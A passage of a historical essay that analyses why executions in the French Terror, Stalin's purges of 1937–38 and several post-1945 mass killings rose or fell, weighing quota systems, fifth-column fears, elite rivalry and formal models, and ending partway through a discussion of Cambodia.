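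Greer attributed most of the Terror to civil war, but not its last two months. By then the government had lost the support of artisans and workers and had little left to rule with except fear. The upper classes made up 57 percent of those condemned in June and July, up from about a quarter before. Greer suspected that Robespierre and his ally Louis-Antoine de Saint-Just meant to complete the Revolution at the expense of its wealthier opponents. But the transfer of trials to Paris may account for part of the increase, because the provincial prisoners worth sending there tended to be important people.

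The remaining explanation is fear inside the government. In March and April 1794 the Committee had sent two rival groups to the guillotine, first the radical followers of Jacques Hébert and then Danton and his friends. Amis de Robespierre's *Robespierre et la loi du 22 prairial*, written for a society that defends his memory, says the Prairial law alarmed the deputies because it seemed to let the Committee put them on trial without the Convention's consent. One of them exclaimed he would blow his brains out if it passed without a delay. The next day, with the Committee absent, the Convention reasserted its sole right to have its members arrested, but the Committee then forced it to back down. Robespierre spoke of intriguers among the deputies and said he would name them when necessary.

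The same article blames the mass trials of Messidor on the rival Committee of General Security, which ran the political police and may have wanted to discredit Robespierre. By then he had stopped attending the Convention and the Committee of Public Safety. His admirers have an obvious motive for blaming others, but his absence does count against the idea that he alone caused the final surge. Rivalry among the leaders explains the quarrel over the law better than it explains the executions, since very few of those executed in those weeks could have threatened anyone in the government. The rise in Paris probably required a combination of a central court with thousands of suspects to try, a law that made convictions quick, and leaders who were afraid to call for mercy.

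### How the Terror ended

On 26 July Robespierre told the Convention that some of its members were conspiring, but again named no one. Any deputy who had quarrelled with him could now expect to be next. The following day, 9 Thermidor, they had him arrested, and on 28 July he was guillotined with 21 of his followers. *From “History of the Guillotine”*, an account hostile to the Revolution, counts 69 more executions on 29 July and 13 on 30 July. Over those three days about 35 people a day were executed in Paris, only slightly fewer than before, but the victims were now Robespierre's supporters.

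The number of death sentences fell quickly after that. The Convention repealed the Prairial law on 1 August and began releasing suspects. Greer recorded 110 death sentences for August 1794, which may be slightly low because he ended his count soon after Robespierre's fall. The Revolutionary Tribunal sat until May 1795. *Juger la « terreur »* (Leuwers, Martin and Salas, 2021) covers its trials of Jean-Baptiste Carrier, who had overseen the drownings at Nantes, and Antoine Fouquier-Tinville, its own former prosecutor.

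The men who overthrew Robespierre were not much milder than he was. Collot d'Herbois, one of his leading opponents on the day he fell, had helped organise the mass executions at Lyon. In a discussion of recent scholarship, the Amis de Robespierre note that the new leaders blamed the whole "system" of terror on Robespierre, which cleared the Convention that had voted for the laws, but kept using much of the same machinery. Some historians now argue that these leaders largely invented the Terror as a distinct period, a view Simonin discusses in *Actualité de la Terreur* (2022). Even so, executions did fall steeply after Thermidor.

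Killing outside the courts increased in some places. In the White Terror of 1795, royalist gangs and relatives of the Terror's victims hunted down Jacobins, who had been safe while their own party ran the country. Most of these attacks were in the south-east, and crowds broke into prisons in Lyon and Marseille to murder Jacobins held there. No count of these killings is as careful as Greer's, so it is hard to say how much they offset the fall in executions, but they were far fewer than the deaths of the winter of 1793–94. In October 1795 the Convention ended its work by granting an amnesty for acts "purely relating to the Revolution", which Baczko (2004) examines in *Briser la guillotine*.

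Consolidation of rule can't explain the fall in executions, because nobody had consolidated it. Crowds invaded the Convention twice in the spring of 1795, and royalists rose against it in October. The government hadn't fully consolidated control of territory either. The war in the Vendée continued on and off until 1796, yet Hallman finds that the government fought it much less brutally after Thermidor. Hallman attributes this to the new leaders' less exclusionary idea of the nation. Some of the change came before Thermidor, since the worst violence by the infernal columns was over by the spring of 1794.

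Military success may still have helped indirectly to end the Terror. While the Republic was losing the war, deputies who disliked the Committee of Public Safety had reason to tolerate it. After the victory at Fleurus, they could turn on Robespierre with less risk to the Republic. But the victory mattered only because Robespierre's colleagues were still able to act together against him, which Stalin's colleagues did not do in 1937.

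Nobody can know what Robespierre would have done if he had won. The nineteenth-century historian Edgar Quinet thought that the longer the Terror lasted, the more its leaders would be forced to prolong it. But executions might have fallen because the tribunal ran out of prisoners. At its late July rate, it would have needed about seven months to execute all 8,000 suspects in the Paris prisons.

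## Why did Soviet executions peak in 1937, long after victory?

Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, some fifteen years after the Bolsheviks won their civil war. The shooting stopped when Stalin ordered it to, whereas the French Terror ended when Robespierre's colleagues overthrew him.

Soviet executions probably peaked in 1937 because Stalin expected a war and feared that people his government had mistreated would side with the enemy, and because the police had quotas to fill, which led them to kill enormous numbers of people. It is harder to say whether this contradicts the expectation that killing declines after consolidation, because that depends on how secure Stalin's own position was in 1937.

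### Arrests and death sentences from 1918 to 1953

The records of the Soviet political police list 799,455 death sentences between 1921 and 1953. Wheatcroft (1999), in *Victims of Stalinism and the Soviet Secret Police*, prints the yearly figures, which officials compiled for Stalin's successors. (They add up to 18 more than the official total.)

| Year | Death sentences | Year | Death sentences | Year | Death sentences |
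|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 9,701 | 1932 | 2,728 | 1943 | 3,579 |
| 1922 | 1,962 | 1933 | 2,154 | 1944 | 3,029 |
| 1923 | 414 | 1934 | 2,056 | 1945 | 4,252 |
| 1924 | 2,550 | 1935 | 1,229 | 1946 | 2,896 |
| 1925 | 2,433 | 1936 | 1,118 | 1947 | 1,105 |
| 1926 | 990 | 1937 | 353,074 | 1948 | 0 |
| 1927 | 2,363 | 1938 | 328,618 | 1949 | 8 |
| 1928 | 869 | 1939 | 2,552 | 1950 | 475 |
| 1929 | 2,109 | 1940 | 1,649 | 1951 | 1,609 |
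| 1930 | 20,201 | 1941 | 8,011 | 1952 | 1,612 |
| 1931 | 10,651 | 1942 | 23,278 | 1953 | 198 |

About 85 percent of these death sentences date from 1937 and 1938, when the government faced no armed challenge. The other years fit the expectation that violence declines after consolidation fairly well. Death sentences fell after the civil war, then rose in 1930, when the state forced peasants into collective farms and met fierce resistance. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) reports that the police counted 13,754 mass protests that year, with about 2.5 million participants. Once the state had won, death sentences fell for six years in a row. They rose again after Germany invaded in 1941.

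Zhemkova's figures for arrests by the political police show a much smaller jump in 1937.

| Year | Arrests | Death sentences | Death sentences per 100 arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 62,817 | 990 | 1.6 |
| 1933 | 505,256 | 2,154 | 0.4 |
| 1936 | 131,268 | 1,118 | 0.9 |
| 1937 | 936,750 | 353,074 | 38 |
| 1938 | 638,509 | 328,618 | 51 |
| 1939 | 44,731 | 2,552 | 5.7 |

Between 1936 and 1937, arrests rose about sevenfold and death sentences more than 300-fold, so the biggest change was in how often an arrest led to a death sentence. In 1933, the police had arrested half a million people and had very few of them shot. The ratios are approximate because some people were sentenced the year after their arrest, but the difference between 1933 and 1937 is too large for that to matter.

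A legal change may have helped keep the figures for 1935 and 1936 so low. Rachinsky (2019), in *“The Lists” of Extrajudicial Convictions in the Period 1937-1938*, notes that in 1934 the government abolished the special boards through which the political police had passed death sentences. The government also abolished the death penalty in May 1947 and didn't restore it until January 1950, so the zero for 1948 doesn't show that the regime had run out of enemies.

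The series omits several large groups of victims. It starts too late to cover the civil war. Gregory and colleagues estimate that there were 250,000 victims away from the battlefield in 1918–20. The series also leaves out 21,857 people, mostly Poles, whom the police shot in 1940 after the Soviet Union occupied eastern Poland. That is about 13 times the number of death sentences recorded for that year. It also excludes wartime executions of deserters.

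Under a 1932 law against stealing public property, ordinary courts also sentenced 5,338 people to death that year and 11,463 the next, though Getty and colleagues think many of them were never executed.

Some local police killed more people than Moscow had authorised. In Turkmenistan, an official investigation found at least 812 unauthorised killings in 1937–38, on top of 3,225 authorised ones. Zhemkova estimates that the Soviet state shot 1.0 to 1.1 million people in all for political reasons. None of these corrections would move the peak from 1937–38.

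Counting deaths in custody would change the pattern more. Wheatcroft's tables show that 248,877 prisoners died in the Gulag camps in 1942, roughly a fifth of everyone held there and ten times the number of death sentences that year. The war also led to mass deportations, including those of 484,000 Chechens and Ingush in 1944. Getty and colleagues cite a report that about 27,000, or 17 percent, of the Crimean Tatars banished to Uzbekistan had died by the end of 1945.

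### How the state organised the killing

Stalin began the largest operation with a telegram to regional party secretaries on 3 July 1937. He told them to find the former kulaks and criminals who had come home from exile or prison, have the most hostile ones shot, and report within five days how many people they proposed to shoot or deport.

On 30 July, Nikolai Yezhov issued Order No. 00447. Yezhov headed the NKVD, the interior ministry, which had run the political police since 1934. The order set quotas, called "limits", for 65 regions and camp authorities. Gregory and colleagues put the total at 75,950 people to be shot and 193,000 to be imprisoned, all within four months. The police chief in Western Siberia had said he could manage 10,924 executions, but Moscow allowed him 5,000.

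Tribunals of three officials, known as troikas, handled the cases. The members were usually the local police chief, party secretary and prosecutor, and they approved the police's recommended sentences without seeing the accused.

The order also invited regional police chiefs to ask for higher limits, and they did. The troikas eventually condemned 386,798 people to death. The first limits covered about 20 percent of these sentences. Increases approved by the Politburo, the party's top committee, covered another 39 percent, and the NKVD approved 34 percent on its own. The remaining 8 percent had no recorded approval.

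The NKVD ran separate "national operations", with no numerical limits, against Poles, Germans, Latvians and other peoples with ties to foreign states. These operations led to 247,157 death sentences, according to Pohl (2005) in *Human Cost of Communism Part IV*. In the operation against Latvians, the police arrested 22,353 people and shot 16,575 of them, according to The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*. Local police often arrested people outside the targeted groups. In the Perm region, only 390 of the 4,142 people arrested in the operation against Germans were German.

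Stalin dealt with more prominent people through lists. Rachinsky counts 43,634 names on the lists for 1937 and 1938, sorted in advance into people to be shot and people to be imprisoned. Stalin signed 357 of the 383 surviving lists from 1936–38, and his deputy Vyacheslav Molotov signed 372. A military court then saw each prisoner for five or ten minutes and almost always imposed the sentence given on the list.

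| Operation | Main targets | Death sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Order 00447 | Former kulaks, criminals and "anti-Soviet elements" | 386,798 |
| National operations | Poles, Germans, Latvians and others | About 247,000 |
| All other cases | Party, state and army leaders, along with many ordinary people | About 48,000 |

The last figure is approximate because it is the total minus the other two. Even so, about 93 percent of the death sentences came from operations aimed mainly at people with no power, so an explanation of the terror that covers only Stalin's rivals leaves out most of the victims.

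In November 1938 Stalin and Molotov signed a decree that ended the mass operations and abolished the troikas. Death sentences fell by 99 percent the following year, and arrests fell to their lowest level since before 1918. Some people on the last lists went free. Stalin replaced Yezhov as head of the NKVD, blamed the agency for the excesses, and later had Yezhov shot.

### Fear of a fifth column

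The historian Oleg Khlevniuk, a contributor to *Stalin's Terror* (McLoughlin and McDermott 2002), attributes the killing mainly to Stalin's fear of a fifth column. Germany and Japan were openly hostile by 1937, and the Spanish Civil War had just made the term famous. Millions of Soviet citizens, including exiled peasants, members of banned parties and religious believers, had reason to welcome an invader. In old age, Molotov defended the terror by saying it had spared the country a fifth column during the war.

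This explanation accounts for why the police targeted nationalities linked to hostile or suspect neighbouring countries. In the autumn of 1937 the government also deported more than 170,000 Koreans from the Far East to prevent them from spying for Japan. The explanation also accounts for why the state killed people who had done nothing. Militias in Catalonia had done the same a year earlier, when they shot right-wingers who might help Franco if he arrived.

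The end of the terror is harder to explain this way. War was closer in November 1938 than in July 1937, since Germany had taken Austria and part of Czechoslovakia. Khlevniuk's supporters can answer that Stalin thought the terror had achieved its purpose, or that the arrests had begun to damage the economy and the army. Both answers are plausible, but either would mean that the level of danger alone didn't determine the level of killing.

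After Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviet government suspected ethnic Germans far more strongly than before. It deported about 927,000 Germans and Finns that year, but did not shoot them at anything like the 1937 rate. Death sentences in 1942 were about one-fifteenth of the 1937 figure, although the count for the war years is less complete. Fear of wartime traitors may have been necessary for the terror, but the same fear could lead to deportation instead of mass execution.

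### Rivals in the party and the army

An older explanation is that Stalin was getting rid of anyone who might replace him. In *The Red Army and the Terror*, Whitewood (2012) notes that writers have usually described the army purge as part of Stalin's drive for total power. The party's losses fit this view. Of the 1,966 delegates to its 1934 congress, the police arrested 1,108 and shot 848.

The army purge was also heaviest at the top. Wheatcroft reports that the police arrested 10,868 of about 144,300 officers in 1937–38, or roughly 8 percent. That is far below the old estimate that the army lost half its officers, though the estimate was about right for generals.

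*The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) examines whether Stalin was reacting to a plot he believed he had found or killing to prevent one. Zakharov and Sonin assembled biographies of 1,844 officers who held a general's rank or its equivalent when the purge began. The state executed at least 780 of them, including two of the five marshals. A third marshal, Vasily Blyukher, died under torture before any trial.

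A simple model helps distinguish a purge aimed at a known plot from a preventive one. Twelve generals stand in a circle, each connected to four others, and the ruler can remove four of them. If he knows of one plotter, he should remove that general and the people around him. If he knows nothing, he should remove every third general, which breaks up the circle so that no large group can organise a coup. So a purge aimed at a known plot should cluster around the plotters, while a preventive purge should be spread out.

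Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the deputy defence minister, was the obvious person to suspect of plotting. The government executed him and other commanders in June 1937 for an invented conspiracy with Germany. Zakharov and Sonin found no clear sign that generals who had served under him or his co-defendants were in more danger than other generals. The risk for those generals was about 5 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that the purge was preventive.

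Age, ethnicity and career history mattered much more. A 40-year-old general had about a 66 percent chance of being shot or imprisoned, or of dying in custody before trial, compared with 38 percent for a 60-year-old of the same rank and background. The risk was 90 percent for Latvians and 53 percent for Russians. Generals who had previously visited Germany on official business were about 13 percentage points more likely to become victims. Veterans of the First Cavalry Army, a civil-war force with close ties to Stalin, were about 12 points less likely.

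Zakharov and Sonin treat the greater danger to younger officers as evidence that Stalin targeted the ablest, since a young general has usually risen quickly. Promotions in the first year of the war with Germany support this reading because they also favoured younger officers. But Zakharov and Sonin also suggest another possible reason, that younger men may be more willing to join a revolt. Either way, a ruler worried mainly about Germany would have wanted to keep good commanders.

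The evidence that Stalin was not reacting to a known plot is weaker than it looks. The margin of error on the 5-point difference runs from about -2 to 11 points, so service under Tukhachevsky could have been nearly as dangerous as a trip to Germany. In the spring of 1937, when the police were preparing the case against Tukhachevsky, his subordinates faced a slightly higher risk of arrest. Stalin may also have believed in a plot without knowing who was in it. He would then have spread the arrests widely, and the pattern would look preventive even though his fear was sincere.

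Rivalry explains the deaths of generals and party leaders well. It doesn't explain why the police shot hundreds of thousands of peasants, petty criminals and Polish workers, unless killing on that scale was itself a weapon in elite rivalry, as one theory holds.

### Social disorder and police quotas

The historian David Shearer, another contributor to *Stalin's Terror*, traces the mass operations to the disorder that collectivisation had caused. Peasants had fled to the towns or escaped from exile, and crime and homelessness had spread. The police spent the early 1930s rounding up people they regarded as socially harmful. In Shearer's account, Order 00447 was the most violent of many such campaigns.

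The order supports Shearer, since it named former kulaks and criminals first. The timing also makes some sense, because many kulaks had received sentences that ran out in the mid-1930s, and Gregory and colleagues report that Yezhov worried about the release of nearly 60,000 a month. The 1936 constitution had also restored the vote to people who had lost it because of their class or past, a group that had made up more than 2 percent of adults. The state had already punished these people without getting rid of them, which gave it a reason to prefer execution this time.

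Disorder was much worse during the famine of 1932 and 1933, yet the police dealt with it mostly through camps and exile. Arrests had been falling for three years before 1937. Shearer argues that the threat of war changed how the leaders saw thieves and runaway peasants, whom they had treated as nuisances in peacetime but now thought might join a rebellion if the Germans invaded. On this account, social disorder explains who was killed, but the killings came in 1937 because the leaders feared war.

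Police incentives help explain why so many people died. The state judged police chiefs partly by whether they met their limits. Gregory and colleagues point out that Soviet factory managers asked for lower targets to make their lives easier, whereas police chiefs asked for higher ones. A chief who found few enemies risked looking like an enemy himself. Rachinsky counts 540 people on special lists of former NKVD staff, whom the state shot without even a brief trial.

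Yezhov encouraged excess killings. He told his officers that an extra thousand deaths would not matter much, and when someone asked about prisoners in their seventies and eighties, he said to shoot them if they could stand.

Incentives can't explain why the operation began, though, and they aren't evidence that Stalin had lost control of it. The initial limits and the Politburo's increases account for nearly 60 percent of the death sentences under Order 00447. Stalin skipped his usual long summer holiday in 1937 and stayed in Moscow while the operation got under way. The best evidence that he could have stopped the killing earlier is how quickly it stopped in November 1938.

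### A model of killing when enemies are hard to identify

The police knew that many of their victims were innocent. Stalin said that a report to the police was useful even if only 5 percent of it was true. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin 2011) argues that killing innocent people could be a rational policy for a ruler who cares only about staying in power and can't tell enemies from loyal citizens.

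In their 2007 working paper's formula, *α* is the share of the population who are enemies, and *θ* is the largest share the ruler can survive. If *α* is no higher than *θ*, the ruler has no need to kill anyone. Otherwise the ruler must remove people until the share of enemies falls to *θ*.

The police label each person as an enemy or as loyal, and they are right with probability *ρ*, which is more than one half. Some of the people they label as enemies are therefore loyal. The share who really are enemies, *s*, is

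*s* = *ρα* / [*ρα* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *α*)]

If the ruler removes a fraction *m* of the population, all of them people with the enemy label, then the share of enemies among those who remain is (*α* − *sm*) / (1 − *m*). Setting this equal to *θ* gives the number the ruler has to remove:

*m* = (*α* − *θ*) / (*s* − *θ*)

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 people, 100 are enemies of the ruler, who can survive if enemies make up no more than 8 percent of the population.

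| How often the police are right (*ρ*) | People removed | Enemies among them | Loyal people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 90% | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 70% | 159 | 33 | 126 |
| 60% | 318 | 45 | 273 |

With poor information, the ruler removes more than three times as many people as there are enemies. Removing a loyal person slightly raises the share of enemies in the remaining population. The ruler accepts this because enemies are a little more common among people with the label than in the whole population.

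When information is poor, a small change in a ruler's security also has a large effect on how many people the ruler removes. In the last row, a ruler who could survive 9 percent would remove 189 people, and one who could survive 10 percent would remove nobody. This is one possible explanation for how a regime could go from very few executions to hundreds of thousands within a year.

Gregory and colleagues compare the model with three of Stalin's campaigns.

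| Campaign | How the police recognised targets | Planned number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of kulaks, first months of 1930 | Property, such as land and livestock | 60,000 shot or sent to camps | 65,000, of whom about 18,000 were shot |
| Order 00447, 1937–38 | Past status or record | 268,950 shot or imprisoned | 767,397, of whom 386,798 were sentenced to death |
| National operations, 1937–38 | Nationality or foreign ties | No limit | About 344,000, of whom about 247,000 were sentenced to death |

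The first two campaigns fit reasonably well. In 1930 the police could identify kulaks fairly accurately because their cows were easy to see. The leadership complained when officials punished poorer peasants by mistake, and it turned down some regions' requests to raise the number of people punished. By 1937 the supposed enemies were hidden among ordinary workers and party members. The leadership invited higher numbers, and it did little about the 50,000 to 60,000 letters of complaint that prosecutors received every month.

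The national operations fit less well. Gregory and colleagues say that the police mislabeled almost no one in these operations, because they knew who was Polish or German. But the police could infer very little from someone being Polish about whether that person would help Poland in a war. If an enemy is a person who would act against the regime, the police had some of their worst information about enemies in these operations.

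The model also fits conviction rates poorly. One version assumes that the police arrest people at random and convict those they label as enemies. If enemies are a minority and the police label people correctly more than half the time, fewer than half of those arrested would be convicted. The actual rate in 1937–38 was about 85 percent, and Getty and colleagues put it at 62 percent even for 1930–36. The police clearly did not arrest at random, and in 1937 they had little interest in finding out who was innocent.

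More basically, nobody can measure *α* or *θ* separately from the killing. Gregory and colleagues describe Stalin as more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which by their model should have meant less killing, yet they also list 1937 among his periods of insecurity. They attribute the increase in killing mainly to Stalin's belief that he had more enemies, but part of their evidence for that belief is his order that police target more kinds of people. They acknowledge that three campaigns in one country can show only whether the facts are consistent with the model.

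The model also does not distinguish between execution, prison and exile. The most striking change in 1937 was the switch from prison to execution, so it leaves out much of what needs explaining.

It also assumes that killing innocent people makes no new enemies. If the police in the example are right 90 percent of the time, they kill 24 enemies and 24 loyal people. Suppose each loyal victim has one relative who then turns against the ruler. The 952 survivors now include 100 enemies, or 10.5 percent, and the ruler is worse off than before the killing.

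Kalyvas's reasoning suggests why Stalin might not have worried about angering his victims' relatives. They are dangerous only if they have a rival to join, and there was none in the Soviet Union in 1937. But the fear of a fifth column was a fear that a rival would soon arrive from abroad. Shooting hundreds of thousands of innocent people gave their families a reason to help an invader, so even if Stalin's aim was rational, his method may have made the danger worse.

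### Was Stalin's rule consolidated in 1937?

There is good evidence that by 1937 no one in the leadership could have removed Stalin. In 1930 the Politburo met regularly and sometimes overruled him, and Gregory and colleagues judge that he was not yet strong enough to have his opponents killed. By 1937 the Politburo no longer held formal meetings, and his former rivals were dead, in prison or out of power. His colleagues signed the death lists alongside him. Stalin later had the wife of one close colleague, Molotov, arrested. When the police took the brother of another, Lazar Kaganovich, Kaganovich said it was none of his business.

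Stalin was arguably still insecure, because his position depended on an army and a police force that could in principle have turned on him, and on avoiding defeat in a war. After the disastrous first days of the German invasion in 1941, he is said to have expected his colleagues to dismiss him, but they asked him to lead the war effort. This suggests that he was safer than he thought, although by then he had killed many of the people who might have acted against him.

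If Stalin did not consolidate his rule until the purges were over, the general claim still holds in a narrower form, that killing declines once a regime has consolidated both territory and rule. In the Soviet Union, that would have happened around 1939. But it is hard to find evidence for that date other than the fall in executions. If the only sign that Stalin had become secure is that the killing ended, the claim is true by definition and the Soviet case can't support it.

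If Stalin had already consolidated his rule by 1937, the claim that violence declines after consolidation fails as a general rule, because the two deadliest years in the series came when nobody could stop him. Consolidation would then have made the killing easier. The comparison between 1930 and 1937 suggests that it did, at least for the party elite.

A third possibility, which fits the evidence best, is that Stalin was secure but did not believe it. Historians have found no serious plot against him in 1937, yet he acted as if he were surrounded by traitors. A ruler whom everyone fears has trouble finding out who is loyal, since loyal and disloyal people tell him the same things. Gaining more power does not solve this problem and may make it worse. If so, killing would decline after rulers consolidate control only if they can recognise that they are safe and have no other reason to kill.

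Stalin remained in power after 1938 but had far fewer people killed. Between February 1939 and January 1940, his Politburo approved three more lists, which condemned nearly a thousand people to death. The NKVD sent two further lists, with 1,050 names in total, in September 1940 and April 1941. Stalin approved neither, even though war with Germany was only months away when the second arrived.

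## Why do regimes that face no armed challenge kill on a large scale?

Other governments have also killed people they already controlled, as the Soviet government did in 1937. *Genocidal Consolidation* (Van der Maat 2020) lists the mass killings since 1945 in which at least 10,000 people died in a year. In roughly 40 percent of them, the victims lived where the government's control was secure. Van der Maat estimates that these killings took between eight and eleven million lives, at least twice as many as died in battle in wars between states.

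Kalyvas's model gives a government little reason to kill people where it faces no armed challenge. Van der Maat argues that the leaders of these regimes were in danger from their own colleagues, and that killing outsiders helped them win that power struggle. If so, they had secured their territory but not their own hold on power, and the expectation that violence declines after consolidation could still hold for regimes that have secured both. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only twelve cases. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge fits the theory fairly well, but China's Cultural Revolution fits it badly.

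### The twelve cases

Van der Maat counts only indiscriminate killing of an ethnic, religious or class group whose obedience the government isn't seeking. He finds 31 cases. In 19, such as Guatemala in 1982, a government fighting guerrillas killed civilians in the areas where they operated, to cut off the guerrillas' food and shelter. The other 12 began in China (1949, 1958 and 1966), Rwanda (1963 and 1994), Indonesia (1965), Nigeria (1966), Uganda (1971), Burundi (1972), Cambodia (1975), Yugoslavia (1991) and Sudan (2002).

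He calls these 12 cases "genocidal consolidation", but that name is accurate only if the theory is right. He sorted the cases with an existing list of guerrilla wars and put a killing in this group if there was no guerrilla war or if the killing spread far beyond the rebel areas. He acknowledges that this procedure does not show what the leaders wanted.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Many people would call the Sudanese government's campaign in Darfur a war against rebels, but van der Maat argues that the government's raids provoked the rebellion.

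A government can also control the place where its victims live while facing an armed enemy elsewhere. Rwanda's government was losing a war against Tutsi-led rebels in 1994 while it killed Tutsi civilians far from the front. In van der Maat's data, a guerrilla war anywhere in the country makes killing in secure areas more likely, perhaps because war makes it easier to raise armed men. China in 1958 and 1966 is a clearer example of a regime that faced no armed challenge, since its government had no guerrillas to fight.

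### How killing outsiders can defeat a rival

When a dictator has a strong rival, whoever loses the power struggle may die, but an open move against the rival could provoke a coup. Van der Maat argues that the dictator can escape this dilemma by massacring some third group, in a process with five overlapping stages.

| Stage | What happens | Rwanda, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite rivalry | Members of the ruling group fear losing power, and perhaps their lives, to each other | Hardliners and reformers among the ruling Hutu compete for the government and the army |
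| Raising forces | The leader arms militias that rivals don't command | The Interahamwe militia recruits among the poor |
| Showing support | The militias kill in public, and frightened bystanders seem to approve | Militias kill by day and make passing Hutu join in |
| Breaking up the rival's following | Local officials have to help, stand aside or resist | Officials in reformist areas resist until militias arrive from neighbouring districts |
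| Purge | The leader removes rivals who have lost their followers | Hardliners remove the reformist generals and regional governors |

The mass killing in Rwanda began after unknown attackers assassinated the president in April 1994. For three days, army units under the reformers fought the hardliners' Presidential Guard in and around the capital. Within two weeks the hardliners controlled every region the government still held. They and their militias killed more than half a million Tutsi.

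An attack on the reformers would have given all their followers a reason to fight together. The massacre of Tutsi let each follower survive by doing nothing, and it exposed those who resisted.

Suppose a leader has 100 local officials, 40 of whom privately support a rival. Militias start killing members of a minority group, and 12 officials try to stop them. Ten of the 12 support the rival, and two support the leader but object to the killing on moral grounds. An official who resists is 83 percent likely to support the rival, compared with 40 percent for an official chosen at random. The leader can kill those 12, while the rival's other 30 supporters avoid drawing attention to themselves.

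The leader learns much less about the 88 who went along, because 30 of them (34 percent) still support the rival. On these numbers, the massacre divides the rival's supporters more effectively than it identifies them.

Van der Maat accepts that this strategy is dangerous, because it drives the targeted group to resist and may bring in a foreign army. He thinks a threatened leader takes these risks because colleagues can strike suddenly and at close range, while a leader who is losing a war usually has time to flee. The rebels defeated Rwanda's government after about three and a half months, but it took three years to capture some of the leading hardliners.

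### How much can twelve cases show?

To test the theory, van der Maat used 2,564 observations of nondemocratic states between 1950 and 2004, each covering one country in one year. He left out rich and very small countries. He measured elite rivalry mainly by whether there had been a coup, an attempted coup or a reported coup plot in the previous year.

| | Country-years | Killings of this kind that began | Share |
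|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of elite rivalry | 292 | 6 | 2.05% |
| No such signs | 2,272 | 6 | 0.26% |

Such killing was therefore about eight times as likely to begin when there were signs of rivalry. The link remained after van der Maat adjusted for income, population, type of government and guerrilla war. He found no clear link between rivalry and the killing of civilians in guerrilla areas, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two kinds of killing might not differ in how they relate to rivalry.

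These numbers are small enough for a few coding decisions to matter. If two of the six killings in the first row belonged in the second, the ratio would fall from about eight to about four. The cases also aren't fully independent, since Mao accounts for three of the 12. Van der Maat got similar results using estimates of each leader's coup risk and using statistical methods for rare events. Those checks make chance a less likely explanation, but they can't correct misclassified cases.

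Rivalry is also far from sufficient for such killing, which began in only 6 of the 292 country-years with signs of rivalry.

A more serious problem is that the signs of rivalry include successful coups. Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in January 1971, so his regime counts as one with elite rivalry when its mass killing began that year. But Amin may have been killing people who had served the previous government, as victors often do just after a war. The data can't easily distinguish a leader whose colleagues threaten him from a new leader who is taking over the state.

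Van der Maat's second test looks at purges, counting only the removal of named people who commanded armed followers, such as generals and heads of the secret police. Leaders carried out such purges in 22 of the 44 country-years of killing in secure areas (50 percent), compared with 13 percent of other years and 11 percent of years when governments were killing civilians in guerrilla areas. The leaders responsible for the 12 cases purged powerful rivals in only 3 of their 87 other years in office, so the pattern isn't simply the result of violent leaders purging and killing all the time.

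This is the strongest of his results, but the deaths may sometimes lead to a purge rather than being meant to achieve one. In 1958 Mao began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the countryside that led to an enormous famine. The disaster turned the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, into a rival. He criticised the campaign in 1959, and Mao purged him.

Van der Maat compared ten leaders who started such killings with leaders who were about as likely to but did not. Those who killed were less likely to die violently or go to prison within five years. They also seemed less likely to lose power to insiders, though that result fell just short of statistical significance.

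Ten leaders is a very small sample, and the comparison leaves out leaders whose colleagues overthrew them before the massacre began, which probably makes the strategy look safer than it is. Five years is also a short time. Grégoire Kayibanda, Rwanda's president during the killings that began in 1963, lost power in a coup in 1973 and died in detention.

### Did leaders kill to remake society?

Valentino (2013), in *Final Solutions*, agrees with van der Maat that mass killing usually starts with a small group of powerful leaders and doesn't need much public support, but they disagree about what the leaders want. Valentino thinks that, outside guerrilla wars, leaders kill groups that stand in the way of the society they want to build. Su, a student reviewing the book, explains that radical communist programmes require overturning a whole economy and relocating huge numbers of people. Control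 of territory makes such programmes possible, so on this account consolidation gives leaders the chance to kill.

Van der Maat objects that ideology explains the timing poorly. A leader who wanted both to transform society and to stay alive should deal with his rivals first and start the dangerous transformation once he was safe. But judging from the data, leaders tend to start killing when they are least safe. He also suspects some circular reasoning, because scholars may judge how radical a leader's ideas were partly by how many people he killed.

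Valentino's side has a good reply for revolutionary regimes. Communists can't remake a country until they have conquered it, so ideology also predicts killing soon after victory. The winners tend to turn on each other then too, because they no longer have a common enemy, so rivalry and killing could coincide without either causing the other. Van der Maat's *Genocidal Consolidation Web Appendix* adjusts for recent victory in a civil war, and the link between rivalry and killing remains. But this is weak evidence, because only two of the 12 killings, those in China in 1949 and Cambodia in 1975, followed such a victory.

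The Holocaust predates van der Maat's data, and it is a serious problem for a general theory of elite rivalry. Hitler had the leaders of his party's own militia shot in 1934. The systematic murder of Jews began in 1941, when he had no serious rival. Van der Maat says we should expect this order from an ideological leader who cares about his own survival. The Wilson Quarterly's *Final Solutions*, a review of Valentino's book, argues that even Valentino makes genocide sound too strategic, since the death camps were rationally planned but served the irrational aim of a Europe without Jews.

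Rivalry explains the timing of the killing better than ideology does where an open struggle for power came just before it, as in Rwanda in 1994 and Indonesia in 1965. But ideology better explains who died, and why the killers so often tried to destroy an entire group when a smaller massacre would have frightened officials just as well. Van der Maat allows that ideology may direct the killers towards particular victims and limit the options that leaders consider.

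### Cambodia, 1975–1979

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, won Cambodia's civil war in April 1975 and ruled until Vietnam overthrew them in January 1979. Most estimates put the number of deaths in those years between 1.5 and 2 million, out of a population of nearly 8 million. These figures include deaths from hunger, disease and overwork as well as executions.

In their first weeks in power, the Khmer Rouge shot many officers and officials of the defeated government, as other victors have done. They also emptied the cities and sent the inhabitants to work in the fields. That decision followed from the leaders' plan for a farming society without money or markets, and elite rivalry isn't needed to explain it.

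The old government was finished, so fear of it can't explain nearly four years of killing. If most of the deaths had occurred because the victors could now reach their enemies, the killing should have fallen sharply after 1975.

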